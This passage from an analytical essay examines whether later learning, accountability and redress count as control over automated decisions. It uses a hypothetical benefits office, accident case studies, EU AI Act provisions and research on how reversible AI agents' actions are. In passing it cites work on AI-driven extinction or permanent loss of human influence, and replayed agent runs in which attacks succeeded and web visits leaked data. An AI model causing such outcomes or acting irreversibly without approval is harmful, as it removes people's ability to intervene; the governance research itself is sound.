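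Leveson therefore treats safety as a "continuous control task" that runs through every level, from the legislature and regulators through company management to the operators and their machines. Each level sets limits on the level below and needs reports back on whether those limits hold. She also draws on research that treats human decisions as parts of a continuing process, in which less successful actions are a natural part of the search for better ones. It seems odd to require separate control over each decision if it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, a later paper by Leveson, argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

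But Leveson's theory doesn't support the further claim that an organisation controls an accident by learning from it, because she treats an accident as the result of inadequate control. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had data from earlier launches showing damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and engineers had warned about how the seals would behave in cold weather. NASA failed to act properly on this feedback. What it learned afterwards could help it control later launches, but it had already failed to control that one. Leveson also writes that engineers must put more emphasis on preventing the first accident, because a single accident can now do so much damage.

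Organisations can also learn the wrong things. Before the leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal in 1984, the company and its Indian subsidiary had cut staff, put off maintenance and stopped using refrigeration. No single decision made the plant unsafe. Managers who cut costs and see no accident get feedback that seems to confirm their decision, so an organisation that responds well to feedback on costs can move steadily towards disaster.

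Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, combine the levels of an organisation with the time at which each exercises control. (Santoni de Sio also co-wrote the theory of tracking and tracing.) Their framework has a technical layer, a socio-technical layer in which people work with the technology, and a governance layer of institutions. Each layer has a place before, during and after the use of a weapon. They fill in the resulting nine places with the instruments of the Dutch armed forces:

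| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement and area of responsibility | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control setting | Feedback in guided weapons | Assessment of the damage |

This partly supports the institutional view, because people exercise control in many places and some of them never see the weapon. However, Verdiesen and her co-authors don't accept that a strong instrument in one place makes up for a missing one elsewhere. People can set a fully autonomous weapon's goal beforehand and review the damage afterwards, but nobody controls the particular actions it takes to reach that goal. They call this a gap, and they find another in the governance layer, where no independent institution monitors the weapon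 while it is in use.

The Dutch example also shows that an institution can have an instrument for every stage without having a complete feedback loop. Commanders can revise the rules of engagement based on after-action reports, but a mission's evaluation often has no effect on the next mandate. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate, while the national government evaluates the mission.

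Manheim and Homewood apply their narrower view of control to the same framework, so they leave out the governance layer and everything after use. In their view, a feedback mechanism that seems to work after deployment is either built in beforehand or a later modification resulting from an oversight or governance decision. The benefits office's monthly count of appeals would be part of its control if the office had planned it from the start, but a rule change that followed a newspaper story would not.

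Manheim and Homewood are right that these two offices differ, since only one of them could have relied on finding the fault. But it is unclear why governance should fall outside control. They cite a definition of control, from research on company boards, as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action. The managers who rewrite the rule after month three have that capacity over the suspensions in month four, and probably more of it than any caseworker.

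### What the office controlled in each period

A new rule seldom removes every error, so suppose this one cuts the share of suspensions that are wrongful from 5% to 1%. In months four to six, the system again suspends 3,000 people, 30 of them wrongly. Under the old rule it would have been 150, so the change prevents 120 wrongful suspensions, but it does not help the 150 people who were wrongly suspended in the first three months.

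The figure of 120 is net, because the new rule may also catch some people whom the old rule would have left alone. It also depends on the claims in both periods being alike. If most of the early errors involved families who were abroad for the summer, the error rate might have fallen in the autumn even under the old rule. In that case the office can't count the improvement as evidence of control.

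During the first three months, the office could decide whether the scheme ran and how many suspensions it issued, but it did not control the error rate. It may have had a target of 1%, but no results came back until day 60, and the rate stayed at 5% throughout. So even someone who places control in the process should say that the office lacked this control while it was wrongly suspending the 150. In months four to six it met the target, and if it could rely on doing so again, it controlled the error rate. Rosenbacke and colleagues require that identifiable people have the time and authority to intervene, so they would want to know more about both periods before saying that the office had control.

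The office could avoid this conclusion by describing its goal differently. Over the six months, it wrongly suspended 180 of 6,000 people, or 3%. If its goal was to bring the monthly error rate down to 1% within half a year, it succeeded, and it could say that it had been in control of that goal even in the months when it got 150 cases wrong.

The office's managers can fairly say that they controlled the improvement if they wrote down the six-month target at the start, had reason to think they could meet it and planned the reviews that would get them there. If they chose the target after seeing the results, they achieved something they had never set out to do. Counting that as control would let any organisation that eventually fixes a problem claim to have been in control from the beginning, by choosing a late enough deadline.

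### From the process to the single decision

In month five, the system wrongly suspends ten people. Even if the office controls the process that produced these suspensions, it doesn't follow that it controlled any one of them. Similarly, a casino controls its income from roulette in the sense that it can rely on its margin over many thousands of spins, but an honest casino doesn't control the individual spins.

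Sometimes controlling a process includes controlling each result. A factory that tests every light bulb before shipping can stop any bulb that doesn't work. If it tests only one bulb in a hundred and uses the results to adjust its machines, it controls the average quality, but a customer may still get a dud that nobody could have caught. The benefits office is like the factory that tests samples, because it uses past appeals to adjust a rule and doesn't check each new suspension.

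Chin and colleagues' own framework rules out the office's inference. They describe control of a goal as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if someone can reliably achieve the goal *g* with the system *s*. Someone is in control of *g* if such a system is available to them. They add that someone can be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is a sub-goal of the other. The office can therefore be in control of the goal "at most 1% of this month's suspensions are wrong" without being in control of the goal "this claimant keeps her payment".

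Under the new rule, 120 more people kept their payments in months four to six than would have under the old rule. For those who kept their payments because of it, the new rule was a limit set in advance. It didn't protect the 30 people whom the system still wrongly suspended.

Defenders of the institutional view can reply that controlling a large system doesn't require controlling every part of it at every moment, since nobody has that much control over an army, a hospital or a ship. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd with a dog, who controls a flock without controlling each sheep. Similarly, if the iceberg had ruptured four of the Titanic's watertight compartments instead of five, the ship could have stayed afloat, and the crew would have lost control of those compartments but not of the ship.

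More control over the parts can reduce control over the whole. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that increasing control in some areas tends to reduce it in others. For example, managers who tell skilled staff exactly how to work may get worse solutions to difficult problems.

This reply answers anyone who says that 30 mistakes prove the office had no control at all. But it doesn't show that the office controlled those 30 decisions. The reply is only that the office could control the process without controlling them, as critics of the inference have been saying.

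The comparison with the flock also leaves out each eligible claimant's right to her own payment. A shepherd who brings home 99 of 100 sheep has mostly succeeded, but a claimant who is wrongly denied her payment isn't helped by 99% of the other decisions being correct. If the office owes each person a correct decision, it has a separate goal for each of them, and in month five it fails at ten of those goals. Chin and colleagues can describe the situation either way, since they hold that control is relative to who has it and at what level. But they also say that control has no bearing on whether a goal is a good one, so a public office can't use their definition to decide whether to aim at a low error rate or at a correct decision in every case.

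A human caseworker would make mistakes too. If she read every file and got 1% of them wrong, she would harm as many people as the new rule does, although she could have decided each case differently. If she got 5% wrong, most claimants would presumably prefer the rule. Control over each decision is valuable, but claimants also have good reason to want fewer mistakes, and the same arrangement may not provide both.

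### People harmed before the lesson

Nobody would have found the fault without the appeals of the 150 people wrongly suspended in the first three months. The new rule prevents 40 wrongful suspensions a month, so in a little under four months it prevents as many as the old rule caused in its first three, and in a year it prevents 480. This is a good reason for the office to keep reviewing its rules, but it doesn't help those 150 people or show that the office had any control over what happened to them.

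The office could also have learned from fewer errors. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, as they might promote an employee, and go back a step when a system does worse than what it replaced. If the office had begun with 100 suspensions a month, the same faulty rule would have affected 15 people in three months. But five errors a month are harder to recognise as a pattern than 50, so the office might have taken longer to find the fault. Testing the rule on old claims, if possible, would have avoided this trade-off.

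### Events that happen only once

The process view has least to offer when a failure leaves no later chance to apply what was learned. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider how AI could contribute to human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They deliberately treat the capacity to monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems separately from the capacity to recover after a catastrophe. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it. If people survived but permanently lost their influence, they might understand what had gone wrong but have no realistic way to act on it, so their loop would still include sensing and decisions but not intervention.

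A defender can answer that disasters usually have precedents. Bhopal had a similar leak the year before, with far less serious consequences, and the Challenger's seals had shown damage on earlier flights. An institution that takes such warnings seriously can learn about a disaster before it happens. This is a good answer, but the correction it describes comes before the disaster, so someone who insists on control in advance can accept it too. If the institution ignores the warnings, what it learns from the disaster itself can affect only later events.

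One-off events also make it harder to know whether anyone is in control. The benefits office can check whether it reliably meets its 1% target by counting errors each month. An institution can't count how often it prevents a catastrophe that could happen only once, so any claim that it controls such an event has to rest on tests, near misses and an understanding of how the system behaves.

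## The view that accountability and redress are separate from control

A person can think the benefits office needs an appeals tribunal without regarding the tribunal as a form of control. The 150 people who wrongly lost their payments want the money back, and many of them will also want to know why it happened and who will answer for it. An office that meets those demands does something valuable even if it never had the power to stop a suspension. People who hold this view think later responses matter for reasons other than control, so they see no need to stretch the word "control" to cover them.

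### What an institution owes after a mistake

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines understand accountability. It discusses Gibbons, who describes four remedies the public expects when a service fails. Redress corrects the error or gives people what they were entitled to in another way. Compensation is money for the harm the error caused. Sanctions penalize whoever was responsible. A guarantee of non-repetition means changing laws, training, budgets or monitoring so that the failure doesn't happen again.

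The benefits office restores the payment on day 60, which is redress. If the claimant borrowed at high interest to pay the rent, she also has a claim to compensation, which the office has not given her. The new rule only partly guarantees non-repetition, because some wrongful suspensions continue. Nobody has faced a sanction, though perhaps none is warranted.

The claimant's right to redress doesn't depend on whether anyone could have prevented the suspension. She was eligible, so the office owes her the money even if no test would have exposed the faulty rule. Control can also exist without redress. A caseworker who opens the claimant's file within the 24 hours, sees the error and lets the suspension go ahead has control over it, but the claimant may never receive the money she is owed if she doesn't appeal.

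### Whether accountability is a kind of control

Scholars of public administration have argued for decades about how accountability relates to control. Many of them now use the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union institutions. Under this definition, an actor has to explain itself to a forum, the forum judges it, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Publishing information isn't enough, because there may be nobody in particular questioning the people who publish it.

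Bovens calls accountability a form of control, but adds that many forms of control are not accountability. A minister can direct an agency through orders, budgets or regulations without anyone having to justify anything. The difficulty is partly linguistic, because in English to control something is to have power over it, while the French *contrôle* has a narrower and more reactive meaning.

Lawyers also disagree about whether accountability is separate from control. The footnotes to Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) cite Baldwin and McCrudden, who treat the two words as synonyms, and Craig, who wants to keep them distinct. Day and Klein take a position in between, suggesting that people can hold someone to account only if they already have some capacity to control that person.

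Mulgan (2000), in *'Accountability'*, warns that using the word more widely may weaken the importance of external scrutiny. In the core sense of accountability, someone calls a person to account for their actions. Writers now also use the word for other things, including institutions that control officials by quite different means. Each extension makes sense because it covers something close to the core practice. But if the benefits office called itself accountable because its caseworkers can cancel suspensions, it would be using the word in this wider sense, and a claimant would still have nobody outside the office to complain to.

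This is a warning against calling every control "accountability". It doesn't directly support the claim that accountability isn't control, which Mulgan doesn't seem to hold. In a passage that Cranefield and Oren quote, Mulgan writes that superiors call subordinates to account, and penalise them if necessary, to bring them under control. Still, mistaking control for accountability is similar to mistaking accountability for control. An office may wrongly conclude that it is accountable because it has a cancel button, or that it can stop its own errors because it has a tribunal.

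Busuioc (2009), in *Accountability, Control and Independence*, distinguishes accountability from control by when each occurs. The article concerns European agencies, specialised bodies that EU institutions set up to work with some independence from politics. Before an agency starts work, the institutions that create it exercise control by writing its mandate. While it works, one of them may steer its decisions, which Busuioc calls ongoing control. Afterwards, the agency submits reports, its director appears before the European Parliament, and auditors examine its accounts. Busuioc uses the word "accountability" only for this last stage.

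Busuioc also argues that accountability rules out direct control. An agency can be independent while being held to account, but not while under ongoing control. An institution needs to hold an agency to account because it has delegated powers to the agency and given up making those decisions itself. If it keeps making them, the agency has little of its own to answer for. Some of the agencies in the study were in roughly this position. The European Commission usually had only one vote on their management boards, but board members told Busuioc that it could block a proposal with a warning before the meeting or by declining to fund it.

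The same reasoning applies when an organisation lets an AI system decide on its own. The less anyone steers individual decisions, the more important it is that someone examines them later, so a demand for strict accountability may be a sign that direct control is already gone. But unlike an agency director, who can explain a decision to parliament and has a career to lose, the benefits office's system has no reasons of its own to defend and nothing at stake. The office still has to answer for the decisions it delegates to software.

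Bovens and Busuioc both count accountability as control after the fact, so neither separates the two completely. Their work does support a more limited separation between examining a decision and directing it, though both can happen before anyone acts on the decision. Bovens notes that a parliamentary committee may make ministers justify their positions before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and may force them to change those positions. Denmark's European affairs committee is especially active in this. The benefits office could do something similar by having each caseworker defend the day's pending suspensions to a supervisor who can cancel them. That meeting would include both accountability and control, but only the supervisor's power to cancel could stop a suspension.

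### Explanations with and without consequences

People can be required to explain themselves without being accountable. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability because they distinguish being held to account from supplying information without commitment. The forum people answer to only has to be able to impose them. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone, yet are often good at getting people redress.

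Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They want organisations to start a record of every consequential decision about an AI system before anyone acts on the decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and later what happened. They argue that this record provides answerability because it identifies someone who has to explain the decision, but that it provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to consequences such as a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a sanction.

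Suppose a manager at the benefits office signs the faulty rule, and an auditor later publishes a report criticising her for not testing it. If nobody has to respond to the report, she is merely answerable. She and the office are accountable if the auditor's finding obliges the office to reopen every case the rule affected, even if she keeps her job.

Consequences for decision-makers can do harm if they are tied to the wrong thing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the quality of a decision, not its outcome. They give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, an official who lost pay for every wrongful suspension could protect herself by suspending nobody.

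The same paper also makes accountability part of its definition of control, which conflicts with the view that the two are separate. Under this definition, someone has control only if they can intervene while the outcome is still open and will have to answer for failing to do so. The reason for the second condition is practical, since people who lose nothing by staying silent often stay silent. But the definition has an odd implication for the caseworker who saw the error and let the suspension through. If her office never asks caseworkers to answer for such things, then she didn't have control, and it becomes harder to say what she did wrong. It seems more accurate to say that she had control but no incentive to use it.

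### Matching accountability to control

This view is close to the theory that Grote, Parker and Crowston present in *Taming artificial intelligence* (2026). They write that control enables people to achieve good outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so. They say someone has control in a situation when she understands what is happening and can influence it predictably. Their main proposition is that AI risks fall when the people who have control are also accountable for the results.

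Accountability and control can each exist without the other. People who are accountable but have no control want to prevent harm and can't, while those who have control but aren't accountable may look after their own interests instead of preventing it. Sometimes the people in control create both problems by passing accountability on to somebody who has no control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person at the end of such a transfer a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with only limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a lamp in the control room showed only that the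 system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the early blame. Grote and colleagues mention a more recent failure of the same general kind, the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not override flawed software.

These cases are good evidence that accountability doesn't bring control. Disciplining the operators at Three Mile Island would not have made the lamp show the position of the valve. The benefits office could make the same mistake by making one caseworker responsible for all wrongful suspensions. With 1,000 suspensions a month and 20 working days of eight hours, she would have less than ten minutes for each file, and being responsible for the errors wouldn't give her more time.

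Grote and colleagues propose their theory without testing it, but they cite some supporting research on people at work. Having to answer for results causes less stress in people who have more say over how they do their jobs. Accountability also reduces biases in judgment only when people understand the biases and their effects.

Matching accountability to control is harder with AI systems that keep learning, because their behaviour depends both on how developers built them and on how customers use them, and neither side fully understands or controls the result. Grote and colleagues recommend that developers, users and others affected share information and negotiate who controls what and who answers for it throughout the system's life. In the benefits office, that might mean the supplier answers for how it tested the system, the managers answer for the rule and for the number of files each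 caseworker gets, and the caseworker answers for the files she had time to read.

### Gaps in responsibility and gaps in control

Philosophers have worried more about the opposite case, in which an AI system does harm and it seems that nobody is to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define such a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that there are no such cases, because the definition contradicts itself:

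1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it, and there is no gap.

They think people see gaps for two reasons. People assume every bad outcome must be somebody's fault, when some are accidents, and they look only at those closest to the harm. In their example, a machine at an industrial plant fails and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because safety measures were not their job, but the safety officers and managers who forgot to put those measures in place are indirectly to blame. The same can hold for a self-driving car, which has no operator. The argument resembles tracing, except that the person who made the earlier mistake needn't be the person closest to the accident.

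The argument from contradiction is valid, but it applies only to responsibility gaps defined in terms of fitting blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks limit their argument to these gaps and acknowledge that there are other useful conceptions. An injured person might instead complain that no one will explain what happened or pay for it, without believing that anyone deserves blame. A legislator can address that complaint by requiring the company to explain and pay whether or not it was at fault.

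Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the problem to worry about is a control gap. An agent has one when its actual causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They set the threshold for a gap by the risk the agent poses. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to unacceptable danger, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes has none if the risk she posed was acceptable, however terrible the accident. Designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who make an artificial agent possible have a duty to close its control gaps. They can do so through meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control, or perhaps one day by building machines that are moral agents themselves.

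This is the system's control over its own behaviour, which differs from a person's control over the system. A self-driving car that reliably brakes for pedestrians may have no control gap even if nobody can stop it from outside. The idea still helps to separate control from what happens afterwards, because a control gap exists before any harm does. If a 5% rate of wrongful suspensions was an unacceptable risk, the benefits office's system had a control gap from its first day, before anyone had lost a payment. Dismissing the manager who approved the rule would not have closed the gap, but changing the rule narrowed it, and would have done so even if nobody had worked out whom to blame.

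### When people expect a review

The best argument against separating accountability from control is that people behave differently when they know they will have to answer for what they do. Bovens writes that many actors anticipate a forum's criticism and adjust their policies before it comes. If so, accountability affects decisions before they are made.

Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI system that will certainly fail without a precaution costing 5,000 and can't fail with it. If the system fails, there is a 10% chance that a regulator will find out and impose a penalty of 100,000. The expected penalty without the precaution is 10,000, so a company that only wants to minimize its expected costs will take the precaution. The regulator has then influenced the outcome even though its powers apply only after a failure, because the prospect of a penalty prevented the harm without any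 review taking place.

Now suppose that the company has only 40,000. A larger penalty would bankrupt it, but it can't lose more than it has, so the expected penalty is 10% of 40,000, or 4,000. That is less than the precaution costs. The company skips it and the system fails. In general, the precaution is worthwhile for such a company only if

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size, *A* is the most the company can pay and *c* is the cost of the precaution. Raising the penalty to a million would change nothing here, because *A* is still 40,000. The regulator could catch more failures, since the precaution becomes worthwhile once the chance of a penalty exceeds 12.5%. It could also refuse to let the company operate unless it has more than 50,000 to lose.

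Real companies also care about their reputations, and their managers may fear bankruptcy more than this arithmetic implies, so some would take the precaution anyway. Others would underestimate the chance of getting caught. The example shows only that the same power to punish can prevent a failure at one company but not at another.

A regulator who punishes outcomes may also punish the wrong company. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives the example of a lender that uses an algorithm to decide who gets credit. Defaults depend partly on the algorithm and partly on who applies and how the economy does, so a regulator who looks only at defaults may penalise a lender for bad luck. The paper proposes applying a rule to the algorithm after it has been trained, ideally checking it before the lender uses it on anyone. A regulator can do this because a trained algorithm already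 contains the policy it will follow, whereas nobody can inspect all of a loan officer's future judgments in advance. This may take more work, since someone has to examine a complicated model. But in the earlier example, an inspector who could check for the precaution and forbid the launch would protect people equally well whether the company had 40,000 or 40 million.

Ordinary redress may give an organisation hardly any reason to be careful. When the benefits office loses an appeal, it pays the claimant only what it already owed her, so the error costs it nothing beyond the work of handling the appeal. When a wrongly suspended claimant doesn't appeal, the office saves money. The tribunal may be excellent at correcting errors for the people who appeal and still do little to reduce the number who need to appeal.

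### Whose conduct a penalty controls

In the example, the threat of a penalty influences the company that deploys the system. The system itself doesn't weigh the 100,000 against anything. It behaves differently only because the company paid for the precaution, so any control the regulator has over the system is indirect and depends on the company's decision.

This can fail at two points. The company with 40,000 could have made its system safe but had no financial reason to. Another company might have every reason to make its system safe but not know how, which would leave it accountable without having control. If no precaution exists, the threat of a penalty can affect only whether the company deploys the system at all. That may be the most important decision, but influencing it is a cruder kind of control than being able to change what the system does.

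Cranefield and Oren would like expected review to influence the system more directly. They imagine software agents that give accounts of their conduct to one another and to people. They argue that a rational agent would prioritise the goals it has to answer for, and put more resources into them, to avoid sanctions. They present this as a research programme. The influence would depend on designers building agents for which a sanction counts as a loss, so it would still start with a choice people make beforehand.

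Accountability can therefore help control what organisations do before a decision, but holding a company to account doesn't give anyone control over the failure under review. When the company with 40,000 skips the precaution, the regulator may take everything it has, but the system will still have failed. The penalty may still influence the next company, because threats work only when people believe them. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about regulators, whose warnings have little effect if everyone knows that an order will never follow. Like the benefits office's change of rule, a penalty can come too late for one decision but in time to affect another. The separation between accountability and control therefore holds for each decision that a forum examines, but not for an accountability system as a whole, which works partly by influencing decisions that nobody will ever need to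 examine.

### How EU law divides the work

EU law puts these functions in separate provisions. Suppose the benefits office is in an EU member state. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits as high-risk. Several of its articles would apply, as would one article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Provision | What it requires or grants | Main function |
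|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use, override its output and stop it | Intervention |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | Monitoring and learning |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Answering to a regulator |
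| AI Act, Article 86 | People can obtain an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that affect them | Answering to the person affected |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means, with safeguards where the law permits them | Prevention and contestation |

Only Article 14 is mainly about changing what the system does while it operates. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They may not manage to do this in practice. A provider can report every incident on time under Article 73 and still fail to satisfy Article 14.

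Article 86 is close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues call answerability. A claimant can ask the office for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't restore her payment, though it may show her what to say in an appeal.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits automated decisions in advance and requires safeguards for those it allows. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefits office, that law has to provide suitable safeguards of its own. Article 22 doesn't say that a decision must be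 put on hold while someone contests it, so a right to contest may lead to intervention before the decision takes effect in one country and to later redress in another.

The provisions also start to apply at different times. The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but 2026 amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A claimant may therefore have a right to contest an automated decision before the AI Act requires anyone to build a way to interrupt it.

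Deterrence is uneven as well. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties concerning high-risk systems. But each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office might face no fine for a breach that costs a private lender millions.

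## Whether later repair can undo a decision

When a claimant wins her appeal on day 60 of a suspension, the benefits office pays her the missing money and records the suspension as reversed. Her balance is correct, but she has still gone 59 days without an income. Whether the appeal undid the decision depends on which effects we count, and by day 60 the office may be unable to reverse some of them.

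### Four responses to one suspension

People use "reverse" to describe several actions the office can take. A caseworker who withdraws a suspension within 24 hours cancels it before it takes effect, and the claimant never misses a payment. Once the payments have stopped, the office can restore the earlier state by restarting them and paying the arrears. It can also compensate her for losses that the arrears don't cover, such as interest on a loan, and it can change its practice for later claimants, as it did when it replaced the faulty rule.

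Suppose her landlord evicts her on day 40 and lets the flat to someone else on day 50. Cancelling the suspension would have prevented the eviction. Restoring the payments on day 60 returns the money, but nobody can give her the old flat back without evicting the new tenant. The office could pay the deposit on another flat, and a generous payment might leave her better housed than before, but her children may already have changed schools.

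### Classes of reversibility

Engineers have a similar problem with AI agents, which can delete files, send messages and change who has access to what. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by what someone could recover afterwards. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

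| Class | What someone can recover | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Reading from a database |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Saving a version of some code |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab |
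| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without permission | Overwriting database entries |

Of the 536 tools, 333 change nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, 115 of the other 203 are irreversible and only 31 are restorable. These labels are uncertain, because when Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo.

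An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A suspension that hasn't yet taken effect can meet all three conditions. Once a payment has stopped, the landlord may act on the missing rent, and restoring the office's records from a backup can't undo that. If the money comes back only through an appeal, the suspension belongs in the "hard to recover" class, even if the office considers appeals routine.

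The compensable class raises a further problem when the decision affects someone else. Waghmare and Sufi's definition requires the party whose action is in question to accept the difference between the old state and the new one. That makes sense when a programmer's agent leaves an empty table in the programmer's own database. In the benefits case, the office would be accepting the difference on behalf of a claimant who might not find it acceptable.

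### When restoring the old state does new damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some common ways of undoing an action work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some cases a colleague then edited the same file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method, which compares versions of the file and removes only the agent's change, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had edited the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

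In a similar case, the agent created a database table, someone added an entry to it, and deleting the table then removed the entry as well. The database now matched its original state exactly, so this would have counted as a perfect recovery in a test that compared only the two states. Similarly, giving the claimant back their old flat would displace the new tenant. The longer a wrong decision stands, the more other people rely on it in good faith, and the more they would lose if it were fully reversed.

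Whether someone can undo an action also depends on details that the action's name doesn't reveal. In the browser versions tested, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a richer editor. In Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, the documented way to undo a saved version usually worked. But during a merge of two versions, it restored the files and lost the record that a merge was under way.

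These small tests used files and databases made for the purpose, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They do support Waghmare and Sufi's conclusion that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone.

The classes are most useful before an action, when someone can still refuse it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of earlier agent runs to see where a gate based on their classes would have required approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack succeeded. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for any change would have paused 18. In the ordinary runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The entire gain came from treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak out, while the simpler rule treats them as harmless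 reading.

### What an agent can roll back

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state consists of its context, beliefs and accumulated information, and software can always return it to an earlier point by removing everything added since. The state of the world includes the files, bookings and payments that the agent has changed, and only some of those changes can be reversed exactly.

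Zhai and colleagues consider what happens when a user changes her mind while the agent is working. If the agent has only read things, there is nothing to undo. It can delete a file it has created. If it has booked a ticket, it can cancel for a fee, and no improvement in its planning will avoid that fee. If it has made a payment that has settled, it can't fully satisfy the new request. They prove these points directly from their definitions, so the proof is less informative than the advice that follows from it. Anyone who wants to limit what is lost when a user changes her mind has to change the tools or put off the irreversible steps until late in the task.

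One method finds the earliest costly or irreversible action that conflicts with a new request, goes back to just before it, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored copy. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it revealed a patient's diagnosis. Treating such messages as irreversible is the safer default, because an agent can't reliably tell which kind of email it has sent.

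Engineers are building systems that plan for repair. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes one that logs an agent's actions and undoes them in reverse order when a task fails, without relying on the language model to work out how to recover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes each action as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable before the agent takes it, and requires explicit permission for those that are not compensable. It also warns that undoing one agent's work gets harder when several agents' actions are interleaved. *POLAR* (2026) works out the sequence of recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so the approver can inspect it.

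Such systems are rare in research on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records from one session to the next. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, coded 435 works related to these agents and found that 27, about 6%, offer any kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving what an agent has stored. Even the 27 is a generous figure. It combines correcting a stored fact, backing out of a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the world such as a payment, and Ding and colleagues say that the last of these is rarer still. (They counted publications, so the figure doesn't show how many agents in use have an undo function.)

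Rolling back only the agent can make things worse. An agent that no longer remembers making a payment may make it again, and Ding and colleagues list duplicate effects among the typical failures. They also want every action to carry a link to the records that led to it. If the benefits office had recorded which rule produced each suspension, it could have found and repaid all 150 people once it discovered the fault, including those who never appealed.

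### Keeping an intervention that works

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, define "reversible" differently. They call a group of agents reversible if an authorised supervisor can remove one of its abilities, keep it removed while the agents adapt, and later restore useful service.

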